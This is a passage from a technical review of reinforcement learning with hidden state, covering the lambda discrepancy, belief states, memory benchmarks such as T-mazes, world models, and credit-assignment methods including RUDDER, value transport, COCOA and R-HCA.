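The disagreement between TD and Monte Carlo values can serve as a test. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, define the lambda discrepancy as the size of the difference between action values learned with two settings of λ:

Λ = ‖Q^λ₁ − Q^λ₂‖

In its practical form, this is the root mean square difference over the observations and actions the agent encounters. The agent can estimate it from experience without knowing what the hidden states are or how many there are.

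In the key-and-door example, the estimates with λ = 0 and λ = 1 differ by ½ for taking the key, ½ for leaving it and 0 for every turn. Comparing only the values of observations would miss this difference, because step 1 has a value of ½ for both values of λ.

Allen and colleagues derive a formula for the values that TD(λ) learns. They are the values of an imaginary environment that keeps its hidden state at each transition with probability λ, and otherwise redraws it from all the states that share the new observation. The factor λ⁹ appears because information about the key must be preserved through nine transitions to reach the door.

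They prove that the discrepancy is zero in every MDP. They also prove that if at least one memoryless policy produces a nonzero discrepancy in an environment, then almost all memoryless policies do. The exceptions have measure zero, so a policy drawn at random has probability zero of being one.

The T-maze, a standard memory test, contains such an exception. The agent walks down a corridor to a junction and must turn up or down. The colour of the first square shows which way the reward lies, but the rest of the corridor looks the same in both cases. If the agent turns up exactly half the time, both colours are followed by the same average return, so TD and Monte Carlo agree, but they disagree if it turns up 51% of the time.

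In some environments the discrepancy is zero for every policy. This is often harmless. If the hidden states always occur in the same proportions whatever the agent has done, one can treat the hidden state as chance, and the environment is equivalent to an MDP.

The test fails on a task called Parity Check. The agent sees two colours in turn, then must go up if they belong to the same colour family and down if they don't. The four possible pairs are equally likely, and neither colour alone indicates the right choice. Every observation therefore has an average return of zero under both methods, although an agent that remembered both colours could always choose correctly. Allen and colleagues argue that such cases are rare, and show that almost any random one-bit memory breaks the symmetry and reveals the discrepancy.

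An agent can also use the discrepancy to find a useful memory, because the discrepancy shrinks when the agent remembers the right thing. In the key-and-door example, a bit that records the choice at step 1 removes the discrepancy, while a bit that records the turn at step 5 leaves it unchanged.

To test this at larger scale, the researchers gave a recurrent network two critics, one with λ near 0 and one with λ near 1, and trained the network both to earn reward and to reduce the difference between their estimates. They used four tasks: Battleship, a version of PacMan with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, in which a rover with unreliable sensors looks for valuable rocks. Over 30 runs per method, the agent with two critics did significantly better on all four tasks than the same recurrent agent with one. In the larger RockSample task, the ordinary agents learned to leave the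 map at once for a sure reward of 10 and never improved on that.

Adding the second critic without the penalty for disagreement didn't help, so the gain seems to come from the penalty. The theorems apply only to values that have converged, so they don't guarantee that the method will work during training. On small, classic problems, the ordinary recurrent agent was already close to optimal, so there was little room for improvement.

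### What an ideal memory would hold

If the agent knows the rules of the environment, the ideal memory is a belief state, which gives the probability of each hidden state in view of everything seen and done so far:

bₜ(s) = P(sₜ = s | hₜ)

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, the standard reference on the subject, brought techniques from operations research to the problem of choosing actions under this kind of uncertainty. After action a and new observation o′, the agent updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

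b′(s′) ∝ P(o′ | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the environment's new state, and the factor in front corrects that prediction using the observation. The sign ∝ means that the agent then rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the agent takes the key but has a hole in its pocket, so it has a 10% chance of losing the key at each step. As before, the key rattles at half of the steps. The belief is a single number, the probability that the agent still has the key.

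| What the agent hears | Belief before listening | Belief after listening |
|---|---|---|
| No rattle | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| No rattle | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| No rattle | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| Rattle | 0.32 | 1 |

In the first row, the agent had the key for certain one step earlier, so the prediction is 0.9. Silence has probability ½ with the key and 1 without it, so the corrected belief is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10) ≈ 0.82.

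The belief is always a Markov state. If two agents have the same belief and take the same actions, their probabilities of future observations and rewards are the same, however they came to hold that belief. A POMDP can therefore be treated as an MDP whose states are beliefs, so in principle all the methods for MDPs apply.

But the update uses P(s′ | s, a) and P(o′ | s′), rules that a learning agent doesn't have. Beliefs are also hard to work with. With n hidden yes-or-no facts, the belief can have 2ⁿ entries, each a continuous number. Murphy reported in 2000 that exact methods could solve only problems with a few dozen states. He also described shortcuts, such as choosing actions as if the state were about to become visible. Agents that use this shortcut never act to gather information, because they assume all uncertainty will vanish anyway.

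The full history is also a Markov state, and the agent can keep it without knowing the rules. TD learning on histories would assign a value of 1 to taking the key and 0 to leaving it, but the agent would need many episodes to see all 512 histories that can lead to the door.

A common compromise is to keep a window of the last few observations, but the number of possible windows also grows quickly with the window's length. *Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Memory Traces* (2025) includes a test environment with 11 different observations, so a window of six can hold 11⁶, or about 1.8 million, different sequences. The paper proposes keeping a fading average of past observations instead, which did better than a window in a T-maze that required a long memory.

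A useful memory can be very small. Peshkin and colleagues describe a cart that drives to a loading point and back to an unloading point without being able to see whether it is loaded. With one bit of memory, set at one end of the track and cleared at the other, the cart can determine which way to go. The bit is stored outside the agent, which has extra actions for changing it, much as a person might leave a book by the door as a reminder. The agent can then learn when to set the bit through ordinary reinforcement learning, although setting it is one more early action whose benefit comes later.

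### How hard the general problem is

*When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) collects the main results on how hard POMDPs can be. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete even when the agent knows all the rules, so it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Estimating the rules from data is at least as hard as recovering a hidden parity rule from noisy examples, a problem that computer scientists believe has no fast solution. In the worst case, the number of episodes needed to learn a nearly optimal policy grows exponentially with the length of an episode.

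A combination lock shows why the number of attempts can grow exponentially. If the door opened only when all nine two-way choices were correct, and the agent could not observe its progress along the way, it would have to try the 512 combinations one by one, taking about 256 attempts on average. With 50 choices, there would be about 10¹⁵ combinations. If the agent could see at every step whether it was still on the right track, it could correct one mistake per attempt, and ten attempts would be enough for the nine choices.

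These are worst cases, and the lock is hard because the observations are useless. Liu and colleagues define a class of POMDPs, called weakly revealing, that excludes such cases. Roughly, any two different mixtures of hidden states must produce observation probabilities that differ by at least some minimum amount, α. In a looser version, the difference can show up over the next several observations. The number of episodes needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. It also grows as the observations become less informative, and *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) cites a guarantee in which the number of episodes is proportional to 1/α².

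Their algorithm still needs an impractical amount of computation. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) addresses this part of the problem under a similar condition, which is that when two beliefs differ by some amount, the observations they predict must differ by at least a fixed fraction c of that amount. The rattling key satisfies this with c = ½, because a 0.4 difference in the probability of having the key changes the probability of a rattle by 0.2. Planning then takes only slightly more than polynomial time, and under a standard assumption in complexity theory no algorithm can do much better.

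The method works because informative observations make old history unnecessary. An agent that forgot it was carrying the key would have a 255 in 256 chance of hearing at least one rattle in the next eight steps. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) builds a learning algorithm on the same fact, that a long enough window of recent actions and observations gives nearly the right belief.

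The silent key has c = 0 and so fails this condition, yet a policy gradient with a baseline needs only about eight episodes for a usable estimate. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary for learning to be tractable. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, still describes the general problem as intractable and reports that the field has responded mainly by looking for manageable special cases.

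### Remembering and assigning credit

An agent that forgets nothing may still fail to learn which of its actions mattered. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) defines two lengths that separate the problem of remembering from the problem of learning which actions mattered.

The memory length of a task is the smallest number of recent steps that predicts the next reward and observation as well as the full history does. The best policy never needs more memory than this and may need less. For a given policy, the credit assignment length is the number of future steps over which rewards must be added up before the best action has a higher total than any other, in the worst case among the situations the policy meets. The credit assignment length of the task is the lowest such number among the optimal policies.

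In the key-and-door example, both lengths are 10. The reward at step 10 depends on the choice at step 1, and one must count that reward to see that taking the key is better than leaving it. But an optimal policy for this task needs no memory.

Ni and colleagues built two T-mazes to separate how long an agent must remember something from how long it must wait for an action to be rewarded. In the passive version, the agent starts on the square with the cue that shows which way to turn. It loses a little reward whenever it fails to move towards the junction, so it quickly learns to walk down the corridor, and its only difficulty is remembering the cue. In the active version, the cue is one square to the left of the start. The agent has to step away from the junction to read it, and that step is rewarded only at the very end.

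| Task with T steps | Memory the best policy needs | Credit assignment length |
|---|---|---|
| Key and door (T = 10) | None | 10 |
| Passive T-maze | T | 1 |
| Active T-maze | T | T |

The researchers used a neural version of Q-learning to train an LSTM, a recurrent network designed to hold information for a long time, and a transformer, which can directly access every step in its window. A perfect agent scores 1.0 in either maze, and the best agent without memory scores 0.5 by guessing at the junction.

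In the passive maze, the transformer solved every length up to 1,500 steps, while the LSTM fell below 0.5 at 250. In the active maze, both failed at 250. The transformer did better than the LSTM at around 100 steps, where a second layer helped. Four layers did no better than two, and none of the transformers solved the long mazes. Results were similar in a picture-based task where the agent fetches a key for a later door.

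How well memory worked also depended on the task. In another picture-based test, the agent saw a colour, collected apples for a while and then had to choose the door of that colour. The transformer collected many more apples than the LSTM, but over long delays it chose the right door only about a third of the time, no better than guessing. Apples made up most of the reward, so remembering the colour added little to it.

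Ni and colleagues conclude that transformers improve memory but not long-term credit assignment. They argue that the agents' failure in the active maze can't have been due to poor memory, since the same network retained information for much longer in the passive maze, or to poor exploration, since the agents did reach the junction.

Even when an agent remembers what it did, TD learning can be slow to assign credit. Suppose the key-and-door agent has a bit that records whether it took the key. If it updates its values in the order that events happen, the effect of the reward moves back one step per rewarded episode. The agent therefore needs ten rewarded episodes before taking the key gains any value, and it would need 250 if the episode had 250 steps. Replaying stored episodes repeatedly speeds this up, but the effect still has to pass through every step in between.

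The argument about exploration is weaker, because reaching the junction doesn't show that an agent often visited the cue first. A later replication with the same training recipe reduces random exploration to one action in T after the first tenth of training. With T = 250 and four possible actions, chance alone then sends the agent left on its first step about once in 1,000 episodes. Reading the cue also doesn't help until the agent has learned to use it at the junction, and it can learn that only from episodes in which it read the cue. The failure at T = 250 probably results from all of these difficulties together.

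### Newer tests of memory

In that replication, reported in *MATE*, Hwang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran both mazes at lengths from 200 to 600. Their transformer again did worse in the active maze than in the passive one. But their LSTM did well in the active maze up to a length of 400, whereas the earlier LSTM had failed at 250. A third design, which adds up a learned code for every step so far, did well in both mazes at every length.

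This shows the type of memory can matter a great deal even when the learning algorithm stays the same. It doesn't quite overturn the earlier result, because Hwang and colleagues changed the task. Their agents see their position in the maze, and in the active version the agents can't move towards the junction on the first step, which removes one reason not to go left. The scores are also the better of only two runs.

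The sum works because the hidden fact doesn't change during the episode. The order of the clues then doesn't affect what they imply, and Hwang and colleagues prove that a large enough sum can support the best policy. Order does matter when the hidden fact can change. If a key might fall out of a pocket, a rattle just now is better evidence that the key is still there than a rattle eight steps ago.

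On tasks that test only memory, newer systems have gone beyond 1,500 steps. *Memo* (2025) used a T-maze with a 2,000-step corridor to test an agent that stores summaries of its past. A recurrent version of the same agent was much less stable, sometimes reaching a perfect score but never holding it for three checkpoints in a row. *Decision Titan* (2026) tested a much shorter gap, placing the cue six steps back and giving a transformer a window of five. The plain transformer failed because the cue was outside its window, but a version that also stores information in its own parameters as it runs solved the maze.

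Keeping a cue isn't always enough. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an endless T-maze, in which each corridor begins with a new cue that must replace the old one. *ALER* (2026) reports these success rates on the same task, with corridors of only two to five squares:

| Number of corridors | No memory | LSTM | Transformer (GTrXL) |
|---|---|---|---|
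| 1 | 26% | 100% | 47% |
| 3 | 1% | 100% | 15% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | 4% |

Here the recurrent network is far ahead, the reverse of the ranking in the long passive maze. The transformer does badly even with a single short corridor, where there is nothing to overwrite, so its window can't explain this. *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that this type of transformer trains unstably when rewards are rare, and notes that it does well on another memory task with regular rewards.

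In *Beyond Sliding Windows*, Nangue Tasse, Riemer and colleagues (2025) let the agent choose what to forget instead of giving it a larger memory. The agent has a fixed number of slots, and whenever a new observation arrives, it decides which stored one to discard. With two slots, one for the cue and one for the current square, agents trained in a passive maze of length 16 turned the right way every time in a maze of length one million. Agents with an ordinary window of 16 observations failed in the longer maze.

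With only two slots, the agent can't tell how far down the corridor it is, so its value predictions are wrong. In a corridor of three squares with γ = 0.9, it predicts about 0.81 where the true value is 0.73. The error does no harm because the best action is the same on every square. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that TD learning can still find the best policy if all histories that leave the same memory have the same value. The corridor violates this condition slightly, since squares nearer the goal are worth more, but the agents learned the task anyway. The key-and-door example violates it completely when the agent remembers nothing, because the same observation at step 5 is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it.

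Choosing to keep the cue in memory is itself an action, and its reward comes only at the junction. With memory size fixed, the agents had more trouble learning what to keep as the corridor grew longer.

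## Can a model or hindsight carry credit back to the action?

An agent with a good memory still has to learn which of its remembered actions earned a reward. It can do this by averaging over episodes, but the number of episodes it needs grows with the number of irrelevant choices. To reduce that number, some researchers have the agent learn a model of the environment and trace the reward back through it. Others start from the outcome and calculate which earlier actions made it more likely.

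### A learned copy of the environment

Tracing a reward directly back to an action requires derivatives of the environment's rules, which the agent doesn't have. The flip-flop experiment instead used an algorithm from Schmidhuber's 1990 paper, which traces the reward back through a model that learns to imitate the environment and then to the controller that chooses the actions. Both networks are recurrent, so they can carry information from earlier steps. The reward reaches the controller as "pain" and "pleasure" inputs with fixed desired values, such as zero for pain.

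Each time step has four stages:

1. The controller computes an action from its current and earlier inputs, and updates a running record of how each of its parameters affects its activity.
2. The agent carries out the action, and the environment returns new inputs, including any pain or pleasure.
3. The model takes the previous inputs and the action, and predicts the new inputs.
4. The model's parameters change to reduce its prediction error, and the controller's parameters change to bring pain and pleasure closer to their desired values.

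To change the controller in stage 4, the algorithm needs the derivatives of the pain with respect to the controller's parameters. It can't get these from the environment, so it calculates the derivatives of the model's predicted pain instead. It updates them at every step, so it doesn't need to store a history or divide experience into episodes.

In the heated room, for example, once the model has learned how much warmth remains after each step, the algorithm can calculate how much a unit of heat at step 1 adds to the warmth at step 10.

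The model has to predict every input, not just pain. Suppose the agent turns up the heater at step 1, reads a thermometer at step 2, adjusts the heater in response, and feels pain from the cold at step 3. A model that predicted only pain could capture how the pain depended on the adjustment, but not how the thermometer reading depended on the first action, so that part of the trace would be missing.

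Predicting every input can also help the model learn what to remember. When the key is silent, only the reward at the door depends on it, so the model gets no feedback about step 1 until step 10. If the key rattles, a model that must predict sounds can learn much sooner that the first choice matters.

The algorithm assumes that its two networks can infer what matters from past inputs and actions, so the agent doesn't need to see the state. Schmidhuber's cart-and-pole experiment tested this for the controller, which received no speed inputs. The controller learned to keep the pole up for more than 1,000 steps in some trials, and over 3,000 from favourable starting positions.

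The model in that experiment was exact, so the result doesn't show that a learned model would have been good enough. In a separate experiment, the controller also saw the speeds, and a critic predicted four kinds of pain, one for each end of the track and one for each direction the pole could fall. Each of the five runs produced a trial of more than 30,000 steps within 750 failures. The two experiments also used different methods, so the hidden speeds may not explain the whole difference in results.

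### Wrong models, deadlock and long delays

A wrong model gives the controller wrong gradients, and small errors grow with the delay. Suppose a room keeps 99% of its warmth at each step but the model has learned 98%. After eight steps, the model will estimate that 0.85 of a unit of heat remains, when the true figure is 0.92. After 98 steps, it will estimate 0.14, when the true figure is 0.37. Both estimates still have the right sign, and Schmidhuber cites earlier work in which Michael Jordan found that a controller can improve with an imperfect model.

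The model can also get worse during training. As the controller's behaviour changes, the model trains on new situations and may predict old ones less accurately.

Another failure, which Schmidhuber calls deadlock, occurs when the controller keeps repeating one action, as in the flip-flop experiment, so the model never learns about the others. His remedy was to let the controller learn how much randomness to add to its actions. He also suggested rewarding the agent for curiosity whenever the model's predictions turned out to be wrong. Training the model beforehand on random actions prevents deadlock too, but then the agent can't adapt if the environment changes significantly.

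He thought long delays were a more serious limitation. A key can stay in a pocket indefinitely, but if a network's internal signal for it shrinks by 10% per step, only about 0.003% of the derivative remains after 98 steps.

Yes-or-no choices, such as whether to take the key, are also still a problem. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) points out that these choices have no derivative, even when the agent has a model.

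### World models as simulators

An agent can avoid both problems by practising inside the model, now called a world model, instead of differentiating through it. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Burchi, Dharejo and Timofte, 2026) describes how this works in Dreamer, a widely used family of agents. One network compresses each observation into a short code. A recurrent network predicts the next code from the earlier codes and actions, and further networks predict the reward and whether the episode continues. The agent then generates 15-step sequences from many starting points and trains its policy and critic on the predicted rewards.

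Fifteen imagined steps can cover a whole key-and-door episode. If the model has learned that the reward depends on the first choice, the agent can try both options thousands of times in imagination without visiting the real door. But if the door were 100 steps away, the imagined sequence would end long before the reward. Credit for taking the key would depend on the critic's prediction at the last imagined step, which would be useful only if the model still retained whether the agent had taken the key. A world model therefore needs a good memory as much as an ordinary critic does.

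The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the game Minecraft as the best illustration of long-range credit assignment with a world model. DreamerV3 was the first algorithm to collect diamonds there from scratch, a task that takes a long series of steps. The result doesn't show how much credit assignment contributed, because the agent also needed exploration and memory.

Memory Maze tests hidden state more directly. The agent moves through a maze with a new random layout in each episode and sees only the view in front of it. The colour of the image border shows which object to find, and each find earns 1 point and sets a new target. Burchi and colleagues report these average scores, where R2I is a version of Dreamer designed for longer memory and IMPALA is an agent without a world model:

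| Player | Training steps | 9 × 9 maze | 15 × 15 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path every time | – | 34.8 | 87.7 |
| Human | – | 26.4 | 67.7 |
| IMPALA | 100 million | 23.5 | 18.5 |
| DreamerV3 | 100 million | 32.7 | 6.0 |
| R2I | 100 million | 32.5 | 20.3 |
| R2I | 400 million | 33.7 | 42.0 |
| R2I, still learning during the test | 400 million | 33.8 | 54.1 |

DreamerV3 beats the human in the small maze but does worse than IMPALA in the large one, so a world model isn't an advantage in itself. DreamerV3's predictions stop matching what it saw earlier. For example, it may predict the wrong surroundings after returning to where it started.

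The agent in the last row keeps training during the test. At the start of each episode it copies its trained networks and updates the copies with what it observes in that maze. This stores the layout in the parameters, where it can last longer than in the recurrent network's running summary. Half of the data in each update comes from old episodes, which stops the networks from fitting too closely to the first few observations.

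A control experiment in a simplified two-dimensional maze shows that the extra computation didn't cause the gain. More training on old episodes alone barely changed DreamerV3's score, from 46 to 47, while adding data from the current episode raised it to 185. The method is slow, though, and takes 0.65 hours per test episode in the large three-dimensional maze.

The maze mostly tests memory, because rewards come fairly often. A human player finds an object about every 60 steps, so the scores don't show whether an agent could connect an early action to a reward thousands of steps later.

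Newer models also relax the requirement to predict every input. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (2026) trains a world model to predict a compressed code of the next observation instead of reconstructing each pixel. On four navigation tasks with rare rewards and much hidden information, the resulting agent scored far higher than comparison agents with the same training budget. Even so, *On Memory* (2025) describes world models as limited by short context and imperfect long-term consistency. R2I fits this description in the large maze, where its errors grow quickly after about 20 predicted steps when the model doesn't learn during the test.

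### Moving the reward to an earlier step

A network that only has to assign credit doesn't need to predict the next image or sound. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, train an LSTM to estimate an episode's total return at every step, using completed episodes as labelled examples. They then replace the reward at each step with the change in the estimate:

r̃ₜ = Ĝₜ − Ĝₜ₋₁

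Here Ĝₜ is the estimated return after the action at step t, and Ĝ₀ is 0.

In the key-and-door example, a trained network estimates a return of 1 as soon as the agent takes the key, and its estimate stays at 1 until the agent reaches the door. The new reward is therefore 1 at step 1 and 0 at every other step. If the agent doesn't take the key, all the new rewards are 0.

The new rewards always add up to the final estimate, because the intermediate estimates cancel out. If the final estimate is wrong, the agent receives the difference as a correction at the end. Each episode therefore keeps its original total reward, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the same policies remain optimal. A badly trained network can still slow learning by giving misleading rewards.

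With a perfect network, the agent can judge each action by its new reward alone. The idle turns then add no noise to the policy gradient, and signal equals noise after one episode instead of the 17 the plain method needed. But training the network takes episodes too. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* describes an implementation that starts training the LSTM only once it has more than 256 episodes and at least two different returns, since the network can't learn what separates good episodes from bad ones if all the returns are the same.

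Seeing the full state can make this method harder to train. If the agent could see the key at the door, the network could predict the return from that last observation and ignore the first action. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this "explaining away". To address it, they give the network the changes between consecutive steps, so the key appears in the input only when the agent takes it.

The proofs assume an MDP, where the agent sees the Markov state. But the LSTM reads the whole sequence, so it can also credit the right action in the key-and-door example, where the key is hidden. It has more trouble when the result of an action is revealed late. Suppose half of all keys are broken, and a click at step 5 reveals whether the agent's key works. After the agent takes the key, the estimated return is ½. At step 5 it changes to 1 or 0, so the turn at that step gets a reward of +½ or −½ that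 it didn't cause. These rewards average out over many episodes, but they add noise.

The researchers compared RUDDER with Monte Carlo and TD methods on three small tasks with adjustable delays. In one, the agent could run away from a bomb for a small immediate reward, or first try to defuse it for a larger reward at the end. RUDDER learned significantly faster on all three tasks, and its lead seemed to grow exponentially with the delay. The agent could see the state in every task.

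The results on 52 Atari games were less clear. Adding RUDDER to PPO, a standard policy-gradient method, made learning faster in 32 games and slower in 20. Final scores were higher in 29 games and lower in 23. The gains were considerable in four games, including *Bowling*, that the researchers selected for their delayed rewards. The researchers also warn that the LSTM has difficulty with very long sequences, and that training it may not be worthwhile when rewards arrive promptly.

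### Transporting value through memory

An agent's memory can also indicate which past step to credit. *Optimizing agent behavior over long time scales by transporting value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent with an external memory that stores a compressed record of every step. To predict future reward, the agent computes a search key and retrieves the records most similar to it. If the agent relies heavily on a record from an early step, an algorithm called Temporal Value Transport adds the value predicted later directly to the reward at that early step, skipping the steps in between.

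At the door, for example, an agent with this memory can predict the reward only by retrieving the record of step 1. The algorithm then credits the choice made at that step. Records of the idle turns don't improve the prediction, so an agent that has learned what to retrieve will ignore them.

The method was designed for hidden state, but it depends on the agent storing the relevant event and learning to retrieve it. Hung and colleagues tested storage and retrieval separately, before adding value transport. Their agent faced a coloured square for five seconds, collected apples for 30 seconds, and then had to choose the matching square from four. It succeeded, while an LSTM without external memory did no better than chance. When choosing, more than 500 steps into the episode, the agent retrieved its records of the first few steps. It needed about the same number of training episodes for delays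 from 0 to 60 seconds.

When the agent had to search two rooms for the square, it also had to learn that searching was worthwhile. Without value transport, it could learn this if the apples were worth nothing. It learned more slowly when a random number of apples gave a point each, because their rewards obscured the effect of the search.

Hung and colleagues give an approximate formula for the ratio of signal to noise in the gradient for the early action:

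SNR ≈ ‖average update‖² / (V × C + noise without the intervening task)

V is the variance of the total reward from the intervening task, and C doesn't depend on the reward. Suppose each of the eight idle steps in the key-and-door example brings a reward of +½ or −½ with equal probability, whichever way the agent turns. These rewards have a total variance of 8 × ¼ = 2. They raise the noise in the key's part of the gradient from 0.0625 to 0.0625 + ¼ × 2 = 0.5625, while the signal stays at 0.0625. The agent now needs nine episodes instead of one for this part alone. With 100 idle steps, it would need 101.

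Value transport can bypass this noise, and Hung and colleagues report that it solved tasks that existing algorithms could not. But retrieving a record doesn't prove that the action at that step caused anything. If an agent happened to be turning left when it saw the coloured square, the left turn could get credit. Hung and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the algorithm are heuristic, and Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that value transport doesn't guarantee the best policy stays the same.

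### Comparing probabilities in hindsight

The hindsight measure from Harutyunyan and colleagues compares how likely an action was given the outcome with how likely the policy made it. By Bayes' rule, the ratio of these probabilities also shows how much the action changed the chance of the outcome:

P(a | h, outcome) / π(a | h) = P(outcome | h, a) / P(outcome | h)

A ratio above 1 means that the action made the outcome more likely, and a ratio of 1 means that it made no difference. In the key-and-door example, with "reward of 1" as the outcome, the ratios are:

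| Action | Probability under the policy | Probability given the reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the key | ½ | 1 | 2 |
| Leaving the key | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Turning left at step 5 | ½ | ½ | 1 |

Multiplying each reward by the ratio and averaging over all episodes gives the action's value. Half of all episodes earn a reward, so taking the key is worth ½ × 2 × 1 = 1 and leaving it is worth ½ × 0 × 1 = 0. So a single rewarded episode updates the agent's estimates for both options, including the one it didn't take.

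The agent has to learn the hindsight probability. It trains a network to predict which action it took, given the situation at the time and the later outcome. This is supervised learning, because the agent has a record of its own actions.

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed two versions, which use different outcomes. The return version uses the total return. The state version uses each later state, and multiplies the reward in that state by the ratio:

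q(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[Σₖ γᵏ × P(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₊ₖ) / π(aₜ | sₜ) × rₜ₊ₖ]

Here r(sₜ, aₜ) is the average immediate reward, and the sum covers every later step, with k counting the steps since the action.

The state version assumes the agent can see the state in which the reward arrives. If it sees only "step 10" at the door, the probability that it took the key is still ½, so the ratio is 1. Taking and leaving the key then both get a value of ½, the same mistake TD(0) makes. The return version still works, because the reward shows whether the agent took the key.

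In one of the experiments that support this, each of two actions usually led to its own state but sometimes to the other's, and the rewards in the two states overlapped. Both versions did better than an ordinary policy gradient when the agent could see which state it had reached, but only the return version did when it couldn't.

Hidden state in the middle of an episode is less of a problem. In another experiment, the first action decided the outcome, and the states after it looked identical until the last one, which revealed the result. The state version learned this task, but an agent using TD predictions over three steps couldn't. When the researchers added random rewards during the episode, the state version held up best. The return version did about as well as an ordinary policy gradient, because random rewards change the return and make it harder to attribute to an action.

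### Crediting rewards instead of states

The state version can also fail when a state contains too much information. Suppose the agent can see whether it has the key, and gets the random rewards of ±½ at the idle steps. When a random reward arrives while the agent holds the key, the state shows that it took the key earlier. The ratio for taking the key is 2, so the method credits that action for a reward it did not cause. The update for taking the key then contains as much noise from these rewards as it would with REINFORCE.

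Meulemans and colleagues prove that the state version is identical to REINFORCE if each sequence of actions always leads to its own distinct state. An agent that uses its full history as the state meets this condition because the history lists all its past actions, so a better memory can make this kind of credit assignment worse.

Their own method is COCOA, short for counterfactual contribution analysis. An action's contribution is the same ratio minus 1, with the reward as the outcome:

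w(s, a, r) = P(a | s, r) / π(a | s) − 1

The contribution to the reward at the door is +1 for taking the key, −1 for leaving it and 0 for the idle turns. The key contributes 0 to a random reward of ±½ on an idle turn, because such rewards are equally common with and without it.

Despite its name, COCOA measures average effects, so it can't tell the coin worlds A and B apart.

The proofs assume a visible state, but COCOA can work without the state in which the reward arrives, as long as it has enough information about the situation in which the agent acted. Bayes' rule still holds if the hindsight network gets the same input as the policy, whether that is a state, an observation or a history. A history makes the network harder to train, because the agent rarely sees the same one twice.

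Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a longer key-and-door task. The agent picks up a key in the first step, chooses between left and right to collect apples of random value, and finally has to open a door to reach a treasure worth less than half as much as an average apple. The state shows whether the agent has the key, so nothing important is hidden.

As the distance grew from 20 to 100 steps, the share of treasure collected fell for all the other methods, including the state version of hindsight credit assignment, while COCOA's stayed fairly stable. At a distance of 100, COCOA with exact hindsight probabilities did as well as a policy gradient with exact action values. With learned networks, COCOA did better than a policy gradient with learned action values, probably because those values have to account for the random apples as well as the treasure.

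COCOA has trouble when different events bring the same reward. If an apple is worth as much as the treasure, the reward value doesn't distinguish them. Meulemans and colleagues therefore built a second version that learns features of the rewarding event and uses them as the outcome. When they gave an apple the same value as the treasure, this version was unaffected, while the simpler one did noticeably worse.

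### Noisy rewards along the way

COCOA credits an action with the whole reward that immediately follows it, as REINFORCE does, and applies the hindsight ratio only to later rewards. *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Ramesh, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that crediting the whole immediate reward can add a great deal of noise. Its method, R-HCA, applies the ratio to immediate rewards too.

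In the key-and-door example with random rewards, COCOA correctly ignores those rewards when it updates the key choice. But when a left turn happens to be followed by +½, COCOA reinforces the turn. R-HCA checks whether left turns are more common before +½ than otherwise. They aren't, so it leaves the turn's probability unchanged.

With perfect hindsight probabilities, we can calculate how many episodes each method needs before the noise in the averaged update is no larger than the signal:

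| Method | No random rewards | Random rewards of ±½ at idle steps |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | 17 | 61 |
| Policy gradient with a baseline of ½ | 8 | 52 |
| COCOA | 1 | 9 |
| R-HCA | 1 | 1 |

Ramesh and colleagues prove that R-HCA is never noisier than COCOA when each episode has only one action, or when the only reward comes at the end. In other tasks, COCOA can be less noisy, because an immediate reward is sometimes linked to later rewards in a way that makes their noise partly cancel.

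The difference in variance can be large. In one test, two actions had average rewards of −0.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 5. When the agent chose each action half the time, the variance of the gradient estimate was 5.99 for COCOA and 0.11 for R-HCA. When it chose the better action 90% of the time, the variances were 2.17 and 0.01.

The researchers also trained agents on a 50-step task about whether to take an umbrella. Only the first action matters. The final reward is +0.02 if that action is right and −0.02 if it is wrong. Each of the other steps brings a random reward of −0.08 or +0.12. The sum of these random rewards over an episode has a standard deviation of about 0.7, which is 35 times the size of the final reward. With learned hindsight networks, R-HCA learned fastest, followed by COCOA. Both did better than ordinary actor-critic agents, which combine a policy gradient with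 a learned critic. The state version of hindsight credit assignment did no better than the actor-critic agents.

### When an ordinary critic works better

Ramesh and colleagues varied the delay and the noise separately in a game where a fruit falls for 39 steps and the agent has to move a paddle under it. The paddle responds only during the first L steps, so a small L means a long delay between the last useful action and the outcome. The agent gains 1 point for catching the fruit and loses 1 point for missing it. Every earlier step gives a random reward of +κ or −κ.

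With κ = 1.5, the random rewards in an episode had a standard deviation of about 9. When the paddle froze after four steps, the actor-critic agent failed almost completely, while R-HCA performed well. The actor-critic agent caught up only when the paddle worked until nearly the end. With κ = 0.5, the standard deviation was about 3, and the actor-critic agent performed best at almost every delay. R-HCA performed about equally well across all these conditions.

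The critic was also better when useful feedback came soon after each action. In CartPole, a pole-balancing task with a reward at every step, the actor-critic agent and both reward-based hindsight methods nearly reached the maximum score, but the actor-critic agent learned slightly faster. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing task, the actor-critic agent learned faster and scored much higher than all the hindsight methods. The reward in Lunar Lander depends on speed, tilt and leg contact together, and Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this makes it hard for a hindsight network to determine which action produced a given reward.

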